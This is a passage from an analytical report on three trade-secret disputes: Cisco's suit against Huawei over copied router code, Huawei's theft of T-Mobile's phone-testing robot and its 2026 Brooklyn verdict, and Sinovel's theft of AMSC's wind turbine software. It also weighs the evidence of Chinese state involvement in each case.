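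The ruling also mattered to 3Com, an American networking firm that competed with Cisco. In March, 3Com had announced a joint venture with Huawei, to which it would contribute $160 million in cash and its operations in China and Japan. 3Com would sell the venture's products under its own brand in the rest of the world. Within days of the injunction, 3Com asked the court to let it join the case and declare that the Huawei-made products did not infringe Cisco's rights (CRN's *New 3Com Enterprise Switch Could Raise Issues In Cisco-Huawei Suit*). Huawei asked for a similar declaration about its new products. The venture would have made Huawei a more serious competitor in the United States, but Cisco sued two months before 3Com announced it, so it can't have been the reason for the lawsuit unless Cisco already knew of the plan.

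### The neutral expert and the settlement

On 1 October 2003 Cisco and Huawei announced that they had asked the court to suspend the case for six months. Huawei would keep to the injunction, and an independent expert would review the changes to its products (Haley (2003), in *Cisco Halts Huawei Suit*). The review took longer than planned, and in April 2004 the companies extended the suspension.

The expert's final report on the source code, dated 15 June 2004, was confidential. Cisco published extracts in October 2012, after Ding claimed that the review had found no infringement. The extracts concern strcmp, a routine that compares two strings. Huawei's developers had written three such routines of their own, but VRP also contained one nearly identical to Cisco's. The comments and spacing matched so exactly that the expert concluded someone had copied the code electronically and inserted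 it. The expert wrote that Huawei had "misappropriated this code" and that two library files from IOS had been compromised. Huawei had replaced the copied library code, but its method was flawed and it had to replace the code again.

The strcmp routine had almost no commercial value, since every C standard library includes one and a competent programmer can write it in minutes. Nobody would go to any trouble to steal it alone, so it probably arrived with a larger body of Cisco code. It also lay outside the EIGRP module, which was all that Huawei had admitted copying. The extracts, which Cisco chose, do not show how much more there was. Cisco invited Huawei to publish the whole report. Huawei answered that its lawyers were reviewing Cisco's post, according to Computerworld's *Cisco accuses Huawei of misstating findings in 10-year-old litigation*.

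Cisco dropped the suit on 28 July 2004. By then Huawei had changed its command-line interface, manuals, help screens and parts of its source code, and the expert had verified its compliance (Haley, *Cisco Withdraws Suit Against Huawei*, 2004). Huawei also agreed to sell only the modified products, worldwide. Cisco thus obtained interface changes that Ward had declined to order. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and each paid its own legal fees (China Daily, *Huawei, Cisco settle IPR dispute*, 2004).

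The settlement left unresolved who supplied the code and whether anyone in Huawei's management knew. The court also did not rule on the patents or on whether copyright protected the interface. After the 2026 verdict, Huawei said that no court had ever found it liable for wilful misappropriation of intellectual property in its civil disputes, but Cisco's suit ended before a court could decide whether Huawei was liable.

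### Evidence of government involvement

Neither Cisco's announcement of its claims nor Ward's opinion mentioned any government official, grant or programme. Ward described the parties as "two sophisticated commercial entities". Chandler said in January 2003 that Cisco had discussed its claims with Chinese officials and believed their government was "as concerned as we are". When Cisco published the expert's findings in 2012, it stressed that the dispute was between private companies, not governments.

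Cisco had commercial reasons to say so. It had been selling equipment in China for almost twenty years by then (Chandler (2012), in *Cisco submitted the following Letter to the Editor of the Washington Post*). In 2003 it reportedly turned away FBI agents who wanted its help with a criminal investigation. Out-Law cited a Financial Times suggestion that such an investigation could endanger Cisco's trade with China, though Cisco did not comment. Cisco also did not need to look for a government role to win its suit.

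Later suspicion of Huawei rests on its state-owned customers and state credit. Its main customers in 2003 included the state-owned carriers China Telecom and China Unicom, according to InternetNews' *3Com Steps Into Cisco-Huawei Wrangle*. From 2004, China Development Bank, a state-owned lender, offered large credit lines to support Huawei's sales abroad. This supported Huawei's business as a whole. The division that sold routers and switches to businesses brought in only about 5% of Huawei's revenue in 2002, and the bank's credit came five years after the EIGRP code reached Huawei's engineers.

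In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that Beijing could use equipment from Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE for espionage (The Star's *Cisco says Huawei misstated facts in 2003 copyright case* (2012)). That warning was about how a government might use a company's products after customers install them, and it has no bearing on who gave an engineer a disk in 1999. The evidence in the civil case shows at most that the Chinese state stood to benefit from a stronger domestic equipment maker.

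## Huawei, T-Mobile's phone-testing robot and the 2026 verdict

Huawei blamed individual employees for the Cisco code in its routers. It gave the same explanation ten years later, after T-Mobile, an American mobile network, caught two Huawei engineers photographing and measuring its phone-testing robot. This time prosecutors had the company's emails, in which engineers in China asked for the information. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets but acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge. The case covered T-Mobile, Cisco and three other companies.

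### What the robot did

T-Mobile began developing the robot, nicknamed Tappy, around 2006. Tappy touched a phone's screen repeatedly, as a person would, while the system recorded how quickly the phone responded, whether it stayed stable and how much battery each task used. It could simulate weeks of use in 72 hours, according to the local newspaper Valley Record. Other American networks tested phones by hand or with software. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2019), which charged two Huawei subsidiaries in Seattle, customers returned significantly fewer phones after T-Mobile introduced Tappy, partly because of the robot.

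T-Mobile advertised Tappy, its phone-testing robot, but refused to sell or license it. The company kept the robots in a laboratory at its headquarters in Bellevue, near Seattle, with badge-controlled entry and security cameras. Its patents had made parts of the system public, but prosecutors argued that nobody could rebuild Tappy from the patents alone.

Huawei had access to Tappy because T-Mobile sold phones that other companies made. Huawei agreed to become a supplier in June 2010, and T-Mobile was its first significant customer in the American phone market. At first only T-Mobile's staff could operate Tappy, but the company later let suppliers send a few approved engineers to test phones that were about to go on sale. In August 2012 Huawei's American phone subsidiary signed two confidentiality agreements for itself and its parent companies, promising not to photograph the robot, reverse-engineer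 it or get around its security. Huawei's engineers started using the laboratory in mid-September as insiders, with badges and a legitimate reason to be there.

### Questions from China

Huawei's phones failed Tappy's tests more often than other suppliers' phones. To catch faults earlier, Huawei's Chinese phone subsidiary began building its own robot, xDeviceRobot. It also planned to use the robot on phones for other networks, including AT&T and the state-owned China Mobile. In May 2012 Huawei asked to buy or license Tappy. T-Mobile declined, partly because it didn't want to improve the phones Huawei supplied to T-Mobile's competitors.

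The requests for information began the next month, when an engineer on the Chinese project, whom prosecutors called F.W., gave American colleagues a list of questions about Tappy. He asked for photographs from several angles, component serial numbers, the camera's resolution and the mechanical arm's speed. T-Mobile answered few of the questions, and the American staff told their colleagues in China that T-Mobile would not share more. In September a director in China wrote that they needed Tappy's specifications as "the benchmarks of products developed by ourselves". A.X., an engineer in the United States with access to the laboratory, sent photographs of the robot and its software interface to China in November, and more on 1 January 2013.

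These emails are strong evidence against the claim that two engineers acted alone, because managers in both countries discussed the requests for most of a year. They also show that the American staff knew the information was confidential. R.Y., the director who relayed many of the questions, warned in January that T-Mobile was "VERY angry" about them. Another engineer suggested asking the manufacturer of the robot's arm instead. In April a manager explained that T-Mobile kept Tappy secret partly because it contained the company's intellectual property. R.Y. still proposed twice that headquarters send its own engineer to try the robot.

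### The arm in the laptop bag

Headquarters sent F.W., who wrote in an email before he left that one purpose of the trip was to go to T-Mobile's laboratory "for reconnaissance" and to collect measurements. On 13 May 2013 A.X. and a colleague used their badges to let him in, and a T-Mobile employee told him to leave. He returned the next day with A.X.'s help and photographed the robot before T-Mobile staff made him leave again. He then sent colleagues in China a six-page technical report with at least seven photographs.

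T-Mobile withdrew the badges of every Huawei engineer except A.X., whom it allowed to finish testing particular phones. On 29 May an engineer in China asked A.X. for the diameter of the tip of the robot's arm. Later that day A.X. put one of the arms in his laptop bag and left with it. T-Mobile noticed the loss the same day. F.W. measured the arm overnight, photographed parts of it beside a measuring device and emailed the results to China. A.X. first denied taking the arm, then said he had found it in his bag, and returned it on 30 May.

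Huawei probably gained little from the arm. R.Y. had told headquarters in April that the most important difference between the two robots was their software, on which T-Mobile had spent far more than on hardware. Photographs and measurements of an arm would not have supplied that software, and Huawei could have asked the manufacturer for the arm's dimensions. The episode looks more like engineers trying to fix a disappointing machine than a planned espionage operation, although the pressure on them came from China and lasted for months.

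### Huawei's investigation and the bonus scheme

In the summer of 2013 Huawei told T-Mobile that investigations in both countries had confirmed that A.X. and F.W. acted on their own, and that it had dismissed them. Its American subsidiary then produced a 23-page report, written by an in-house lawyer and the head of human resources. They called the events of May "isolated incidents" and wrote that F.W. had sent four photographs to China, but left out his technical report, A.X.'s earlier photographs and the long series of requests. When T-Mobile asked for the two men's emails about Tappy, the head of human resources declined and said there were not many. Prosecutors later charged Huawei with obstructing justice, alleging that it had misled T-Mobile to limit the lawsuit it expected.

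On 10 July 2013, during the internal investigation, Huawei's Chinese phone subsidiary launched a bonus scheme for employees who obtained competitors' confidential information. Employees were to post what they found on an internal website, or send the most sensitive material by encrypted email to a special mailbox. A "competition management group" would award monthly bonuses based on the value of the information, and twice a year the three most productive regions would win a prize. The subsidiary promised not to punish anyone who followed the policy.

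The best evidence that the scheme existed is an email that the American subsidiary's head of human resources sent to all staff two days after it began. The email acknowledged that employees "could possibly earn a monetary award" for sending competitors' confidential information to China, but said that the subsidiary prohibited this. It added that such rewards might be normal in some foreign countries. The email refers to "collecting" information, while "stole" is the prosecutors' word, and a salesperson can learn a competitor's confidential prices from a customer without stealing anything. The scheme can't have prompted A.X. to take the arm, because it began six weeks afterwards, but its existence makes it harder to believe that Huawei's Chinese management regarded his conduct as a breach of company values.

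### The civil award and the Seattle charges

T-Mobile sued Huawei in federal court in Seattle in 2014 and won $4.8 million in damages in 2017 (WJCT, *A Robot Named 'Tappy'*). After the 2026 verdict, Huawei said that no court had ever ordered it to pay damages for misappropriating trade secrets (The Korea Times). If that is right, the $4.8 million was for something else, most likely the broken confidentiality agreements.

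A grand jury in Seattle indicted Huawei's Chinese and American phone subsidiaries in January 2019. The ten counts were conspiracy to steal trade secrets, attempted theft of trade secrets, seven counts of wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications) and obstruction of justice. Huawei had maintained that it and T-Mobile had already settled the Tappy allegations. The subsidiaries pleaded not guilty in February, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported, and the judge set a trial for 2 March 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Telecommunications Device Manufacturer and its U.S. Affiliate Arraigned*.

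That trial did not take place as planned, and in February 2020 prosecutors in Brooklyn added the Tappy allegations to a much larger case. It is unclear whether the Seattle charges are still open. If they are, Huawei could argue that a second trial for conspiring to steal the same robot's secrets would violate the constitutional ban on double jeopardy.

### The racketeering charge

Prosecutors in Brooklyn had already charged Huawei with deceiving banks about its business in Iran. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) replaced the earlier indictment and listed 16 counts, including racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to steal trade secrets from six companies.

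Prosecutors used a racketeering law that prohibits investing the income from a pattern of crimes in a business. They alleged that Huawei, its American phone subsidiary and its American research arm, Futurewei, had agreed to do this from 1999 onwards. They said the companies stole technology, saved the cost of developing it, lied to officials and banks, and used the income to expand Huawei's business worldwide. The charge allowed prosecutors to present thefts from the early 2000s and bank meetings from 2013 as parts of a single scheme, and helped them include episodes that were too old to charge separately.

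Huawei asked the court to dismiss 13 of the 16 counts and called itself "a prosecutorial target in search of a crime". It called the indictment a product of the Justice Department's "ill-founded" China Initiative (Techstrong.it). On 1 July 2025, Judge Ann Donnelly refused to dismiss most of the case, according to Business Standard's *US judge rules Huawei to face criminal charges over tech theft*. She decided only that the allegations were sufficient for a trial.

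Prosecutors narrowed the case in April 2026, dropping two fraud counts and changing some wording about the banks, according to MLex's *Huawei faces fourth superseding indictment in US racketeering case* (2026). Days later Donnelly moved the trial from May to September. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Huawei racketeering trial delayed to September after US unseals trimmed-down case* that prosecutors expected to need two to three months to present their evidence.

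### Whether any charge required a government's involvement

No count in the 2020 indictment required prosecutors to prove that the Chinese government benefited from a theft, knew about it or ordered it. They charged the thefts under section 1832, the ordinary trade secret offence, and named Huawei and three of its subsidiaries as the intended beneficiaries. The Seattle charges also rested on section 1832 and required only that someone other than T-Mobile would benefit. Prosecutors were pursuing economic espionage charges under section 1831 against Pangang at the time, but did not bring them in either Huawei case. The changes MLex reported in April 2026 concerned fraud counts and banks, so the theft charge presumably stayed the same.

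| Charge in the 2020 indictment | Counts | Foreign government involved in the charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racketeering conspiracy | 1 | None |
| Conspiracy to steal trade secrets | 1 | None |
| Conspiracy to defraud the companies that owned the technology | 1 | None |
| Bank fraud, wire fraud and related conspiracies against banks | 6 | None |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing sanctions enforcement | 1 | None |
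| Violating sanctions, and conspiring to do so | 4 | Iran, as a recipient of services |
| Conspiracy to launder money | 1 | Iran, through the sanctions charges |
| Conspiracy to obstruct justice | 1 | None |

The sanctions counts did not require the involvement of Iran's government either, because the regulations prohibit providing American services to anyone in Iran. Prosecutors did allege that Huawei had installed surveillance equipment that Iran used against protesters in 2009, but supplying Iran's government is not evidence that China's government directed Huawei's thefts.

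Prosecutors alleged no role for the Chinese state, which proves little by itself, but the emails about Tappy show a sufficient commercial motive. Huawei needed its phones to pass an important customer's tests, and its own robot did not work as well as Tappy. The closest link to the Chinese state is that better testing would also have improved the phones Huawei sold to China Mobile. The case therefore sits at the bottom of the scale of state involvement, and the benefit to the state was slight.

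### Motorola, Fujitsu, Quintel and CNEX

Prosecutors did not name the six victims in the 2020 indictment, but five of the descriptions match Cisco, Motorola Solutions, Fujitsu, Quintel USA and T-Mobile, all identified in the trial's court records. Prosecutors also went beyond Cisco's 2003 civil claims, alleging that Huawei had wiped the memory of recalled routers before Cisco could examine them.

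Of the allegations against Huawei, the Motorola one involved the most senior person, its founder, Ren Zhengfei. According to prosecutors, a Motorola engineer with more than 40 patents met Ren several times between about 2000 and 2003, and turned down an offer to join Huawei because he did not want to leave his team. In March 2003, weeks after one of these meetings, he emailed Ren a 50-page specification for a Motorola base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to a network. He wrote that it was the document "you asked" for, and every page was marked as Motorola's confidential property. If the email is genuine and means what it appears to, Huawei cannot blame this episode on junior staff.

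In July 2004, someone found a Huawei employee in a booth at a Chicago trade show in the middle of the night, photographing the circuits of a networking device after taking off its cover. By elimination, the booth was Fujitsu's. His badge listed his employer as "Weihua", which is Huawei with the syllables reversed. Huawei said he was a junior engineer who had attended in a personal capacity. In a résumé he gave the American government years later, he described himself as a senior research engineer at Huawei until July 2004.

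The allegation about Quintel, which developed mobile network antennas, concerned a broken confidentiality agreement. Quintel, as a possible partner, described its technology to Huawei and Futurewei under that agreement in September 2009. About five weeks later, Futurewei filed a provisional patent application that prosecutors said relied largely on what Quintel had disclosed. They said Huawei's income from products that used the technology was about $22 million by 2016. A jury can compare the application's text and filing date with Quintel's slides, so this claim depends less on memory than the others.

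The sixth company matches CNEX Labs, a Californian start-up that designed controllers for solid-state storage drives. Ronnie Huang founded CNEX in 2013, three days after he resigned from Futurewei. Huawei sued him and the company in 2017, accusing them of stealing its trade secrets, and CNEX countersued. In 2019 a Texas jury rejected Huawei's trade secret claims and found that Huawei had misappropriated CNEX's secrets, but it awarded no damages because CNEX had suffered no material harm, according to the law firm Orrick. The lack of damages helps to explain Huawei's careful wording about never having to pay damages for misappropriation.

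Prosecutors alleged that Huawei also used a professor at a Chinese research university to study CNEX's hardware. They said he signed a contract in December 2016 to develop memory software for Huawei, then licensed a CNEX circuit board for research without mentioning the contract, and sent Huawei his test results in breach of the licence. Of the people in the indictment, he comes closest to representing a Chinese public institution, but prosecutors described him as working for Huawei.

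CNEX appears to have dropped out of the criminal case before the trial. Donnelly's July 2025 ruling covered six companies, but The Next Web's *Huawei’s US racketeering trial opens with prosecutors calling it a criminal enterprise* (2026) counted five, and CNEX was not among the victims named after the verdict. The 2026 conviction therefore adds nothing to the Texas jury's findings about CNEX.

### The trial

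Jury selection began on 8 September 2026, and the lawyers gave opening statements the next day. Prosecutor Taylor Stout summed up 20 years of Huawei's conduct as "Theft, lies, cover-up". Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, told jurors the case was about "competition, not conspiracy". The defence again blamed individual employees, and argued that a few incidents in a company of more than 200,000 people did not make a conspiracy. In his closing argument, Heberlig said that prosecutors had relied on former employees with a grudge, that much of the supposedly stolen material was already public, and that Huawei had paid billions of dollars to license other companies' technology. Prosecutor Meredith Arfa told the jury that Huawei's leaders had set the tone by committing crimes themselves.

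Twelve of the original 16 counts concerned banks and sanctions. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei secretly controlled Skycom, a Hong Kong company operating in Iran, and lied about this to banks, one of which cleared more than $100 million of Skycom-related transactions through the United States. They also accused Huawei of concealing its business in North Korea. In 2022 the court dismissed the charges against Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and Ren's daughter, under an agreement with prosecutors, but the judge ruled that prosecutors could use her admissions against the company. Huawei argued that no evidence showed it knew that clearing the dollar transactions would break sanctions law.

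On 24 November the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. *Federal jury convicts Huawei of stealing US trade secrets, violating Iran sanctions* (Betz, 2026) reports that three subsidiaries were also convicted. Jurors acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Two other counts from the April revision were no longer in the case, for reasons that are unclear. Donnelly is due to sentence the company in September 2027, and penalties could reach billions of dollars. Huawei said it would appeal.

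### What the jury decided

Prosecutors presented the verdict as confirmation of their whole case. Joseph Nocella, the chief federal prosecutor in Brooklyn, referred to Huawei's "decades-long pattern" of endangering national security and violating the integrity of American commerce. Heberlig emphasised the acquittal on racketeering, which he told reporters was the only count that tied all the allegations together. He said the jury had "repudiated the central government narrative" (Inquisitr's *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but convicts it of bank fraud* (2026)).

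Heberlig is right that the acquittal matters, because prosecutors asked the jury to find that Huawei had built its business on the proceeds of crime, and the jury did not. But jurors do not explain their verdicts, and they could have acquitted on narrow grounds. They may have doubted that thefts of router code and lies about Iran belonged to one pattern, or that Huawei had agreed to invest the proceeds in the way the charge required. The alleged pattern included theft of trade secrets and bank fraud, and the jury convicted Huawei of bank fraud and of conspiring to steal secrets. Huawei was therefore wrong to say that the racketeering acquittal showed the allegations to "lack factual basis."

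The theft conviction is also narrower than Nocella's description. The charge was conspiracy to steal one or more trade secrets from any of the victims, so the jury could have convicted on the T-Mobile evidence alone, and a general guilty verdict does not show which accounts the jury believed. The verdict also does not show that Ren or other executives were involved, because under American law a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, if they act at least partly for its benefit. The jury could have accepted much of Heberlig's description of a few misbehaving employees and still convicted the company.

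His other main argument was that information must be secret to be stolen as a trade secret. This has some force for Tappy, since T-Mobile had patented parts of the system and another company made the arm. But American appeals courts have held that a defendant who believed the information was a trade secret can be guilty of conspiring to steal it even if it wasn't one. The emails in which Huawei staff explained why T-Mobile would not share the information are good evidence of that belief.

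## Sinovel and AMSC's wind turbine software

In January 2018 a federal jury in Madison, Wisconsin, convicted Sinovel Wind Group of stealing trade secrets from American Superconductor (AMSC), which supplied its turbines' electronics. Sinovel, a Beijing company, was once among the world's largest makers of wind turbines. Huawei's lawyers blamed individual employees for the copying at Cisco and T-Mobile, but that defence was harder for Sinovel to use because its chairman had signed a contract with the engineer who stole the software.

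### Software for a voltage drop

In Sinovel's turbines, an AMSC power converter turned the generator's uneven output into electricity that matched the grid, and an AMSC industrial computer adjusted the blades and kept the turbine facing the wind. AMSC wrote the converter's software, called PM3000, in Wisconsin. It kept the source code for its control software at a research centre in Klagenfurt, Austria.

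The software mattered most when the grid's voltage dropped. Josh Mayers, the FBI agent who ran the investigation, compared such a drop to house lights dimming in a rainstorm in an interview with Michigan State University's A-CAPP Center (2021). A voltage drop can send a damaging surge of current through a turbine's converter, so a turbine without special controls disconnects to protect itself. If hundreds disconnect at once, the grid loses their power when it is already short, and a brief drop can turn into a blackout. Low-voltage ride-through software keeps the turbine running and connected until the voltage recovers.

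Thousands of Chinese turbines lacked ride-through technology. In April 2011, 1,346 of them shut down suddenly and disrupted the grid in two provinces (Riley and Vance, *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies*, Bloomberg, 2012). Chinese regulators were proposing to make owners add ride-through to existing turbines, and AMSC expected Sinovel to buy the upgrade from it.

AMSC gave Sinovel its software in compiled form but kept the source code on a server that had no internet connection and that only a few employees could access. In Stahl's *The Great Brain Robbery* (2016), a CBS report, AMSC's chief executive, Daniel McGahn, said that Sinovel had tried to figure out how the system worked but could not get past an encrypted protocol. The encryption was probably weaker than he suggested, because in July 2011 AMSC's investigators found a Sinovel turbine running an older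 version of the software that, according to Riley and Vance, Sinovel's engineers had decrypted. But a compiled program is hard to modify even after it is decrypted, so Sinovel needed the source code to add ride-through to its turbines without AMSC.

### A supplier with one large customer

Sinovel accounted for 67%, 70% and 68% of AMSC's revenue in the three financial years to March 2011, according to AMSC's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to American regulators. A supplier that depends this heavily on one customer can't easily stop deliveries over late payment, because it would lose most of its income. By the end of March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC about $62 million before tax, and some of the bills were more than six months old.

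Sinovel also had a lot to gain from copying. The price of a standard Chinese turbine had fallen by about 40% because more than 80 manufacturers were competing in a market that analysts thought could support about ten. Sinovel's long-term contracts held AMSC's prices steady, so AMSC's share of the cost of a Sinovel turbine rose from 12% in 2008 to 18% in 2011, by one consultant's estimate. Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $700 million of further AMSC products and services, which it could avoid if it could make the electronics itself.

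Sinovel had begun to prepare an alternative to AMSC. In 2010 Sinovel's chairman, Han Junliang, helped to set up Dalian Guotong Electric, a maker of power converters, and became chairman of that company too. Sinovel took a 20% stake. Starting a rival supplier is legal, and a manufacturer that depends on one source for a critical part has good reason to do it, but Guotong's converters needed software.

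### Recruiting the engineer

Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer, headed the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. He had spent a lot of time in China working with Sinovel, so its managers knew what he had access to. They began recruiting him in 2010. That December he sent them his AMSC employment contract to review, and by January they were looking for a flat for him in Beijing.

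On 26 February 2011 Zhao Haichun, a technology manager at Sinovel, emailed Karabasevic a contract worth 11 million renminbi, about $1.7 million, according to the indictment quoted in Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*. The money, spread over six years, would have roughly doubled his pay. Riley and Vance reported that investigators later found a copy, signed by Han, in a locked closet in the Beijing flat. McGahn told CBS that Sinovel had also offered Karabasevic women. A message from Karabasevic to a Sinovel executive lends this some support: "All girls need money. I need girls. Sinovel needs me."

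On 7 March, while still working for AMSC, Karabasevic downloaded the PM3000 source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Riley and Vance report that he resigned at the end of the month, and his lawyer later said he had been unhappy in the job. AMSC let him keep a company email account while it looked for a replacement, and he still had access to its network in May, according to a report reposted by BreachExchange as *Sinovel Wind Group found guilty of IP theft valued at $800 million*. Cutting off his access when he resigned would have been sensible, but it probably wouldn't have saved the converter code, which he had downloaded about three weeks earlier.

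Karabasevic took the stolen source code to China and also emailed it to a Sinovel employee. From 10 May, he spent five days in a Beijing flat adapting the code to run on existing turbines. He then went to a wind farm with three Sinovel employees to test it.

Bribing an insider was an effective way around AMSC's protections. Encryption and offline servers keep out remote hackers, but engineers who maintain the code must be able to read it, and staff inside the building can reach the servers. AMSC had deliberately kept its source code out of China and divided the work between countries, but one manager in Austria could fetch code from Wisconsin. Hiring him also gave Sinovel his knowledge of how to change the software, which hackers could not have copied. His promised pay was about 0.2% of the $800 million in products and services that Sinovel avoided paying for.

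### The turbine that kept spinning

On 31 March 2011 Sinovel refused AMSC shipments worth about $65 million and stopped paying its bills. AMSC at first thought this was temporary, and told investors on 5 April that it believed Sinovel wanted to reduce its inventory. AMSC (2011) did not mention theft. AMSC's shares lost 40% of their value in a day.

AMSC discovered the tampering while testing new control software on a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert. It had programmed the turbine to stop when the test period ended, but the blades kept turning. In June three technicians climbed the tower, copied the software and sent it to Klagenfurt, where their colleagues found that someone had altered it, which required the source code.

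The investigators narrowed the suspects to three people in Klagenfurt. Log files showed that someone had loaded the altered code onto the turbine on 2 and 10 June, when two of the three were not in China. Karabasevic was there, reading his AMSC email from computers at locations matching Sinovel's offices and wind farms. He was easy to catch because he and Sinovel had put almost everything in writing. On his work laptop, specialists recovered hundreds of messages to Sinovel employees that he had tried to delete.

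In July AMSC's staff opened another Sinovel turbine and found a nearly identical Guotong converter in place of AMSC's. AMSC told a Beijing court that the stolen code was already in more than 1,000 turbines.

Sinovel supplied four turbines to sites in the Massachusetts towns of Charlestown, Fairhaven and Scituate, according to an AMSC statement reported in EE Power's *China's Sinovel Indicted in the United States for Stealing AMSC Trade Secrets*. When Sinovel commissioned the turbines, it installed software compiled from the stolen source code. The state of Massachusetts had bought one of the turbines with federal stimulus money. The turbines' builders and operators helped the FBI, which gave prosecutors physical evidence within reach of an American court. The download from Wisconsin gave them a second link to the United States.

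### The conviction and what Sinovel paid

Austrian police arrested Karabasevic in July 2011. He confessed, and an Austrian court convicted him that September. Power Magazine reported a sentence of three years in prison, while Riley and Vance reported one year in jail and two on probation, which is probably a fuller description of the same sentence. The court also ordered him to pay his former employer $270,000.

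American prosecutors charged Sinovel, Karabasevic, Zhao and Su Liying, the deputy head of Sinovel's research department, in June 2013. Sinovel was easier to summon than Pangang because the trial court treated its American subsidiary as part of the same company and accepted a summons delivered there. Sinovel tried to appeal before the trial and failed. After an 11-day trial, the jury convicted it on 24 January 2018 of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. None of the three individuals stood trial in the United States.

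On 6 July 2018 Judge James Peterson found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million because of the theft. He fined Sinovel $1.5 million, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* called the statutory maximum. The fine is surprisingly low, because the department had said in 2013 that Sinovel faced up to twice the loss on each charge, or more than $1.6 billion, and the trade secret law alone allowed a fine of $5 million for a company. The fine equals the general federal limit of $500,000 for each of three convictions. One possible explanation is that American juries, not judges, must find the facts that raise a criminal fine above its ordinary limit, and this jury may not have been asked to calculate the loss.

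Most of what Sinovel paid came from a settlement that the companies had signed three days earlier. It agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, which the court accepted as restitution, and it also had to pay $850,000 to the operators of the Massachusetts turbines. With the fine, the total was $59.85 million:

$$\frac{57.5 + 1.5 + 0.85}{550} \approx 0.109$$

Sinovel therefore paid at most about 11% of the loss the court had found, and the fine was less than 0.3% of it.

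Even that share overstates what AMSC recovered for the theft, because the $57.5 million also settled the companies' contract disputes. The agreement, published in AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018), described both instalments as "overdue payment". The total was less than the $62 million that AMSC said Sinovel owed in 2011 for goods already delivered. In return, AMSC licensed Sinovel to use the software in its main type of turbine at no further charge, but withheld the converter's source code. AMSC also agreed to ask the Justice Department to consider dropping the charges against Su and Zhao.

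AMSC had reason to accept the settlement because Sinovel had less than $100 million in available cash (IPWatchdog, 2018), and a larger award might have been impossible to collect. Sinovel paid the last instalment in December 2018, more than four months early.

According to trial evidence, AMSC lost almost 700 jobs and more than $1 billion in share value after the theft. But Sinovel had $1.7 billion of unsold inventory at the end of 2010, so it would probably have ordered less from AMSC in 2011 anyway. AMSC also restated its results for two quarters of 2010 because it had recorded revenue from Chinese customers who might not pay. Some of the lost jobs would probably have been cut even without the theft, though Sinovel would have found it much harder to stop buying from AMSC altogether if it had no substitute for the software.

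### Sinovel's account and the Chinese courts

Sinovel denied stealing anything and said AMSC had supplied poor products. It claimed to have asked repeatedly for better converters and proper service. In a January 2018 stock exchange filing, it said that AMSC's goods "had not met the requirements" of their agreement and that it had therefore asked to end the contract in October 2011 (Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Wind Power Firm Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*).

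Faulty converters could explain why Sinovel refused deliveries, but not why it hired AMSC's engineer, Karabasevic, and ran AMSC's code in its turbines. Sinovel also sent Karabasevic his contract eight months before it asked to end its contract with AMSC, which also weakens this explanation. Sinovel again did not admit theft when it announced the settlement to investors.

AMSC also sued in China, which few foreign victims do. In September 2011 it asked the Beijing Arbitration Commission to make Sinovel pay its bills and accept the remaining orders, and it later filed claims over the software in Chinese courts. It sought $1.2 billion in all. Sinovel responded with claims of $207 million over defective equipment and other problems.

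Sinovel exaggerated when it told an American appeals court in 2015 that it had won a "complete victory" in the Chinese courts. When the companies settled three years later, they listed four unfinished proceedings: two arbitrations, a copyright or trade secret claim against Sinovel and three employees in Beijing's intellectual property court, and a case in the Beijing High People's Court. The High People's Court case was numbered as an appeal, so Sinovel may well have won an earlier round. Because the settlement ended all four, AMSC never got a final Chinese ruling on whether Sinovel had stolen its software.

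### Sinovel's ties to the state

Prosecutors charged Sinovel with ordinary trade secret theft under section 1832, and Sinovel itself raised its link to the Chinese government. In the Seventh Circuit's *Sinovel Wind Grp. Co., Ltd v. Crabb* (2015), the company argued that a trial would offend China's dignity because the government owned 18% of its shares. The judges rejected this because the immunity statute requires a majority stake. An 18% holding also does not make Sinovel a state-owned enterprise, although the A-CAPP Center's *Brand Protection Stories Podcast* page describes it as an "18% Chinese State Owned Enterprise".

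Sinovel's other connections to the state were closer than its shareholding suggests. Han had spent 17 years at Dalian Heavy Industry, a state-owned manufacturer that became a major shareholder in Sinovel and its biggest backer. Another large investor was a private equity firm co-founded by the son of Wen Jiabao, then China's premier. An unnamed former American diplomat told Riley and Vance that Han's friendship with the head of the National Energy Administration may have let him see regulations early and given him an advantage in bidding. These ties could explain how Sinovel won 47% of a huge state wind project in 2008, but they are weak evidence about the theft.

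State policy helped create the motive. A 2005 clean energy law led to a programme of very large wind farms, and the proposed ride-through rules made AMSC's software more valuable. The government wanted turbines that stayed connected to the grid, but it had no obvious reason to care whose code they ran.

AMSC gave the Beijing police a file on three Sinovel employees named by Karabasevic, and the police declined to open a criminal investigation. This is at least some evidence that the state knew of the theft and did not act, although only after it had happened. The government's shareholding adds modest support. Nothing in the emails, the confession or the trial evidence that prosecutors described suggests that an official told Sinovel to recruit Karabasevic.

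The strongest claim of direct state action concerns a later break-in, in early 2012, when someone sent AMSC's managers forged emails containing spyware shortly before an arbitration hearing in Beijing. CrowdStrike, a security company that AMSC hired to investigate, told CBS that a few recipients had opened the attachment and let the hackers into the network. Its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch attributed the attack "with great confidence" to Unit 61398 of the Chinese military. The company inferred from the choice of recipients that the hackers wanted AMSC's legal strategy.

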